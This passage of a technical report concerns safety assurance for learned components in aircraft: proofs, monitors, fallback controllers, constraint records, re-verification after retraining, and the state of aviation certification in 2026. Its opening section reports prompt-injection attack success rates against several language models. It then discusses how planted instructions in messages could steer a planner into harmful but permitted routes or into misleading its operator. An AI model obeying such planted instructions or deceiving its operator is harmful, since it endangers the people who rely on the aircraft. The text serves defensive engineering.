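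| Opus 4.6 | restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

An adaptive attack changes in response to earlier failures, which may be why Opus 4.8 has a higher attack success rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6. The two tests differ, so the rates do not show that the newer model is weaker.

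The setting matters more than the model in this table. Every attempt against the same model failed in one environment, and most succeeded in another. An engineer therefore cannot apply a rate from a coding test to a planner that reads radio messages.

The chance of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, which suggests that some targets resisted every attempt while others failed after only a few. For Fable 5, an assessor has to know whether the 0.41 percent is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and they are independent, an attacker with 200 tries has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

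Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result up to then on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for planted instructions. These results support the claim that attacks have become harder, but not the claim that a model never obeys planted instructions.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

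In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic need stronger assurance than tests can give. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model

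The closed-loop proofs for cruise control and aircraft have all three parts on a small scale. This approach helps with the planner because the specification concerns effects. If every plan that can reach the flight controls is safe in the world model, the proof needs no definition of "planted" or "obeys".

Proofs have become easier to produce since 2024. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that language models paired with the proof checker Lean now produce machine-checked proofs. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) used Lean to prove a result about systems made of many parts, such as a team of supervised AI agents. The whole system meets its specification if every part follows its own rules and each supervisor approves only joint steps that satisfy the shared rules. Engineers still have to prove that the running software and its effects on the world match the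 model used in the proof.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the most serious threats involve processes too complex to model. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that many desirable properties of language models come from human ethics, which is not formal. They consider local failures inevitable because there are so many possible inputs, and regard statistical certificates as the strongest guarantees attainable in real use. Zheng and colleagues favor explicit world models but warn that sensor noise carries over into them and that the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete.

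A defender can answer that a world model does not have to be exact, because it can include a margin of error, as the term W does for the aircraft's motion, and that a partial specification can still exclude particular disasters. This answer works for harms such as an aircraft leaving its permitted area, which geometry and the equations of motion are enough to describe, and engineers can start on these now. The critics are right about harms such as the planner misleading its operator. Proving that this never happens would require a model of how the operator interprets what the planner writes, and no such model exists.

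### Constraints on actions in place of understanding

A practical fallback is to constrain what the planner's plans can contain instead of how it interprets its input. For the aircraft, the new constraint is that no waypoint may lie outside the permitted area. A small program between the planner and the flight controls checks each plan, which is a list of waypoints, and rejects any plan that breaks this rule. Like a shield for a physical controller, the program works regardless of the network's weights.

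The wording must cover the aircraft's path between waypoints as well as the waypoints themselves. Suppose the permitted area is a square ten miles wide with a two-mile no-fly zone in the middle. Two waypoints on opposite sides of the zone are both permitted, but the straight leg between them crosses it.

For a convex area, one without dents or holes, checking the ends of each leg is enough. Each edge of the area is a condition a·x ≤ b on the position x. The points on the leg from p to q are x = (1 − t)p + tq, for t between 0 and 1. If p and q both satisfy the condition, then

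a·x = (1 − t)(a·p) + t(a·q) ≤ (1 − t)b + tb = b

and the whole leg lies inside. The area with the no-fly zone is not convex, but engineers can divide it into convex pieces and require each leg to lie within one of them. The program then needs only a few comparisons per leg, and engineers can prove it correct.

The aircraft also needs room to turn. At 200 feet per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, its turning radius is about 3,820 feet. If it starts a right-angle turn at a waypoint, it overshoots the waypoint by that distance. The program therefore has to use an area smaller on all sides by at least 3,820 feet plus the navigation error. The collision-avoidance network can still turn the aircraft off its route, so the proof covers plans and not the whole flight.

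The protection also depends on how engineers connect the program:

- every command from the planner passes through it
- the planner can change neither the program nor its map
- it rejects any plan that it cannot read completely
- a message can change the permitted area only if the sender has the authority and the aircraft can confirm who sent it

Zheng and colleagues recommend this division of labor more generally. They recommend formal proofs for small components and interfaces whose correctness engineers can specify, and advise against letting a large model control the physical system directly.

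Robots raise the same problem when they use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defense for such models against physical attacks on what the camera sees. Defenses designed for image classifiers can require several predictions to agree exactly, which does not suit a robot's continuous movements. A certificate for one prediction also does not cover the states the robot reaches later, just as a check of a single advisory does not cover a whole flight. *LEAP* instead defines valid actions in Lean, so that a program can check a proposed action before the robot tries it.

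A rule that only forbids actions is easy to satisfy by doing nothing. Gopinath therefore requires two limits:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_max is the set of permitted behaviors, L_system is what the system can actually do, and L_min is what it must be able to do. A program that rejected every plan would stay within L_max, but the aircraft would never take off. Engineers should therefore also test how many legitimate missions the program accepts.

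### Harmful plans made of permitted actions

A planted instruction can still cause harm within the permitted area. Further rules on actions can prevent some of these harms, but each rule leaves others possible.

| Harm | Rule that a program can check | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft runs out of fuel | route length plus a reserve is within range | a pointless detour that uses up the daylight |
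| The camera records a private house | the camera runs only over listed fields | surveying the wrong listed field |
| The route reveals a secret destination | the aircraft follows one of several standard routes | revealing it in a radio message |

No list of such rules can replace the original constraint. A plan to survey the second field should be accepted if the operator asked for it and rejected if an attacker did. The waypoints are identical, so a program that checks only the plan must give the same result in both cases.

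Engineers can narrow this gap by limiting what outside messages can affect. Suppose the operator approves five complete missions before takeoff, and a separate program lets messages influence only the choice among them. The most an attacker can then do is trigger the worst of the five, and analysts can examine each mission individually. However, the aircraft can no longer respond to events that nobody foresaw, which was the reason for using a language model.

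The alternative is to ask the operator to confirm any new route. If the planner writes the explanation that the operator reads, a planted instruction can influence the explanation too. The checking program should therefore draw the proposed route on a map directly from the waypoints and mark what has changed since the last approved plan. The operator can still approve a bad route, especially after dozens of harmless requests.

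## Combining the checks and renewing them after changes

Proofs, tests and monitors produce separate results, but each result depends on assumptions that another check has to cover. Each result also stops being valid when the network, the aircraft or its surroundings change. A written record for each constraint makes uncovered assumptions and outdated results easier to spot.

### A record for each constraint

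Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for every learned component, with the assumptions under which it should work and the properties that its outputs should then have. A constraint record does the same for a single constraint. This is how it might look for two constraints on the collision-avoidance network:

| Entry | 500-foot separation | Bounded sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | At 200 ft/s, the aircraft never comes within 500 ft of an intruder flying at 185 ft/s unless they are vertically separated. | For each encounter on the attached list, an error of up to 500 ft in the reported position does not change the advisory. |
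| Check | Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof; in flight, a monitor of predicted distance | proof about the network alone, for each listed encounter |
| Domain covered | encounters that begin outside the system's range, at this one pair of speeds | a box around each listed encounter, such as 4,500 to 5,500 ft and 0.1 radians either way for an intruder at 5,000 ft |
| Assumptions | exact sensors, instant response to advisories, an intruder that flies straight, inputs rounded on board as in the proof | exact speeds and headings, the right one of the 45 networks, a margin for rounding |
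| Left over | other speeds, turning intruders, the time between one-second checks | unlisted encounters, larger errors, whether the advisory is correct |
| Who watches it | flight-control team, which reviews every alarm and every encounter at other speeds | navigation team, which reviews every disagreement between radar and reported position |

The "left over" entry should include numbers where possible. At these speeds, the aircraft can move 385 feet relative to each other in one second. If they are exactly 500 feet apart at two successive checks, they could be √(500² − 192.5²), or about 460 feet, apart halfway between. The proof therefore guarantees about 40 feet less separation than stated, and a larger collision zone in the proof would fix this.

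Together, the two records still do not establish separation when sensors are inaccurate. The separation proof assumes exact sensors. The sensor-error proof does not remove the need for that assumption, because it covers only the listed encounters and no network is robust everywhere. The team has to either repeat the closed-loop proof with sensor errors included or limit the claim to flights with accurate position reports.

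Sensor errors between 500 and 600 feet can also go uncovered, because the sensor-error proof covers errors only up to 500 feet and the radar alarm can miss errors of up to 600 feet. Lowering the alarm threshold from 500 to 400 feet closes this gap, except during the two seconds before the alarm sounds.

Such comparisons are impossible if the operating domain is vaguely defined. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for defining the domain. The method defined the domain of an airborne collision-avoidance system in finer detail than earlier definitions had.

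### The arithmetic of a combined claim

Suppose that a proof covers 95 percent of encounters and that a monitor hands the rest to a fallback controller. The monitor misses 1 percent of the encounters that leave the proved region. An unprotected encounter outside that region ends in a violation once in 1,000 times, and the fallback fails once in 10,000. The probabilities per encounter are then

missed exits: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

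fallback failures: 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000005

The total is about 5.5 violations per million encounters, and fallback failures cause about ten times as many as missed exits. A perfect monitor would reduce the total only to 5 per million. A fallback that fails one time in 100,000 would reduce it to just under 1 per million.

The 95 percent figure is too high, because the separation proof in the record covers only one pair of speeds and almost every real encounter would fall outside it. If every encounter did, the total would be 20 times higher, about 109 in a million.

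The sum also assumes no violations inside the proved region, which is correct only while the proof's assumptions hold. If the aircraft responds more slowly than the proof assumes in one of every 10,000 encounters in that region, and one in 100 of those slow responses ends in a violation, that adds about 0.95 violations per million encounters, more than the missed exits add.

Each of the four probabilities needs its own evidence. If the team has only 95 percent confidence in each probability's upper limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 20 percent. For 95 percent confidence in the total, the team needs 98.75 percent confidence in each limit. Showing the fallback's limit then takes about 44,000 trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 at 95 percent.

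Multiplying the averages also assumes that the encounters the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the others outside the proved region. This is doubtful, because an unusual encounter may cause errors in both the monitor and the network. If one in 10 missed encounters ended in a violation instead of one in 1,000, missed encounters alone would account for 50 violations per million encounters overall.

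A spoofed sensor can break the assumption completely, because a false position report can make the network, monitor and fallback fail together if they all rely on it. If an attacker succeeds in one of 100,000 encounters, this adds 10 violations per million encounters, almost twice as many as all the other causes together. The team can't estimate the frequency of such attacks from past traffic, so it should report the spoofing scenario separately. It should also give the monitor an independent sensor.

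### What voids the evidence

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or compressing the network | proofs and test statistics that involve the network | proofs about the monitor and fallback that hold for any network |
| Different traffic, weather or airport | collision rates, conformal error limits, the share of encounters outside the proved region | proofs whose input ranges and plant equations still apply |
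| New sensor | alarm thresholds, measured error limits | proofs about the network over the same inputs |
| New aircraft computer or compiler | the match between the verified function and the deployed network | the proof about the mathematical function |
| New kind of attack | the completeness of the loss scenarios | proofs of existing constraints, as worded |

Unlike the other changes, a new attack can make the list of constraints inadequate even if every result remains correct. The team then has to add the new loss scenario to the hazard analysis and derive any missing constraints before running more checks.

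The table also gives a reason to keep the network out of as many proofs as possible. With the method of Teuber and colleagues, the proof about permitted actions still holds after retraining, and engineers only have to repeat the check that the network stays within those actions. With a monitor and fallback, they don't have to repeat the safety proof, but a worse network may trigger the fallback more often, which would change the combined calculation.

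Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects an impact analysis after any change, even a small one, to the hardware or software that runs the network. An earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Zheng and colleagues likewise want contracts to have version numbers and to be updated when the model, its training data or its operating domain changes.

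### Re-verifying an updated network

Incremental verification uses the old proof to speed up the new one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool for this called IVAN. It uses the tree of cases that branch and bound produces, in which every split creates two branches:

1. Verify the original network and save the tree.
2. Remove the splits that did little to tighten the bounds.
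3. Compute new bounds for the updated network on each remaining final case.
4. Split further wherever a bound is still too loose.

IVAN reuses only the choice of splits from the old proof and recomputes every bound with the new weights, so an outdated tree can slow the new proof but cannot make a false constraint look true. In one query, pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

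Ugare and colleagues also worked out when the old tree is certain to suffice if only the last layer changes. The change to that layer's weights must be no larger than the proof's margin divided by the largest size of the values entering the layer. The earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the constraint y ≤ 1.5, gives an example. In both cases y is at most 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and the two ReLU values together have a size of at most 1. The old tree therefore still proves the constraint after any change of size up to 0.5 to the two output weights.

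On ACAS Xu networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as verifying from scratch when the weights were rounded to 16-bit integers, and 3.1 times as fast for 8-bit integers. The speedup shrinks as the changes get larger. When Ugare and colleagues altered every weight at random by up to 2 percent, IVAN was still faster on all five image networks. At up to 10 percent, it was slower than verifying from scratch on four of them, and full retraining can change weights by far more.

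*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves the reasons for each contradiction instead of the whole tree. For example, if two ReLUs being inactive is enough to rule out a violation, it saves only those two states. It then checks whether each saved combination still rules out a violation in the compressed network. For ACAS Xu networks with rounded weights, at least 90 percent of the combinations still did in every case, and the new proofs took about a fourteenth of the time.

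The method was less reliable for pruning, which removes connections from a network. In about a sixth of the queries on pruned digit classifiers, no more than 20 percent of the combinations survived, and three queries took much longer than they would have from scratch. Li and Li compared the method only with their own plain solver and acknowledge that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. Neither tool's speedup shows whether the aircraft's integer arithmetic matches the verified function.

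When the network stays the same but a new query covers a smaller set of inputs, a verifier can reuse the combinations of ReLU states it has already found impossible, because a combination that is impossible for the larger set is also impossible for any subset. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* and made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. If the larger query was already proved, the smaller one needs no new proof, so the method is useful mainly when the earlier query ended in a counterexample or a timeout.

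When a verifier checks many queries around the same image, it can save a region of intermediate values for which it has already proved that the rest of the network satisfies the property. It can then stop checking a new query once that query's intermediate values all fall inside the region. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit varies widely between networks and can disappear when different queries leave different ReLUs undecided. Their tool estimates the benefit first and skips the reuse if it is unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

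For networks the size of ACAS Xu, it is usually better to verify from scratch. The best verifiers in 2026 settled all 186 standard queries within 116 seconds each, at most six hours in total, and a fresh run doesn't depend on files from earlier runs. Reuse would matter more for proofs such as the braking analysis by Akinwande and colleagues, which took 1,043 hours. But the speedups from reuse apply to queries about the network alone, so they don't show how much time reuse would save on a closed-loop proof after retraining.

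### What aviation authorities accept in late 2026

The European framework is still largely in draft, according to EASA (2026) and EUROCAE's web page *WG-114*. The WG-114 committee is writing an industry standard with the American body SAE.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance, published March 2024 | data quality, tests on independent data, limits on errors for new data, robustness |
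| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft from June 2026; comments closed August 12 | extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications, November 2025 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics |
| EASA and Collins Aerospace, ForMuLA | research report, April 2023 | proofs of stability, robustness and intended behavior |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft; target date December 31, 2026 | records of requirements, data, training and verification; a match between trained and deployed model |
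| ASTM F3269 | published standard practice | assurance of the monitor and fallback |

EASA's guidance calls for both statistics and evidence about whole ranges of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that testing alone cannot meet the objectives. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

In its summary of ForMuLA, a project with Collins Aerospace, EASA concludes that formal methods can support several certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground, a far less critical task than avoiding a collision. Ladner and colleagues still include Collins Aerospace's remaining-life networks in the yearly verifier competition. The queries test robustness and monotonicity,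 with shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given input. ACAS Xu was one of three use cases in a later EASA project on approving machine learning.

For the aircraft, the choice of verifier matters less than the limits on how critical a network's function can be. Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks below level B that were trained offline on labeled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), sets the same limits. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training requirement because they learned offline from a table, but a network that is the last protection against a collision would presumably be too critical.

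The draft standard also leaves out information security, so following it would not address the spoofed position report. EUROCAE plans a separate security report with the same target date as the standard. That date has been pushed back once, from June 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates on how a network was developed instead of on the deployed network. The agency wants measured evidence of properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes. Tests can supply the evidence on expected error, and a verifier can help with sensitivity.

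Under ASTM F3269, engineers instead assure the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, and the network itself may remain unassured. This suits a network that nobody can verify. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that EASA does not lower the required level of assurance merely because a network is part of a larger system. Before building the system, a team that relies on a fallback should therefore agree with the authority on how much evidence the network still needs.
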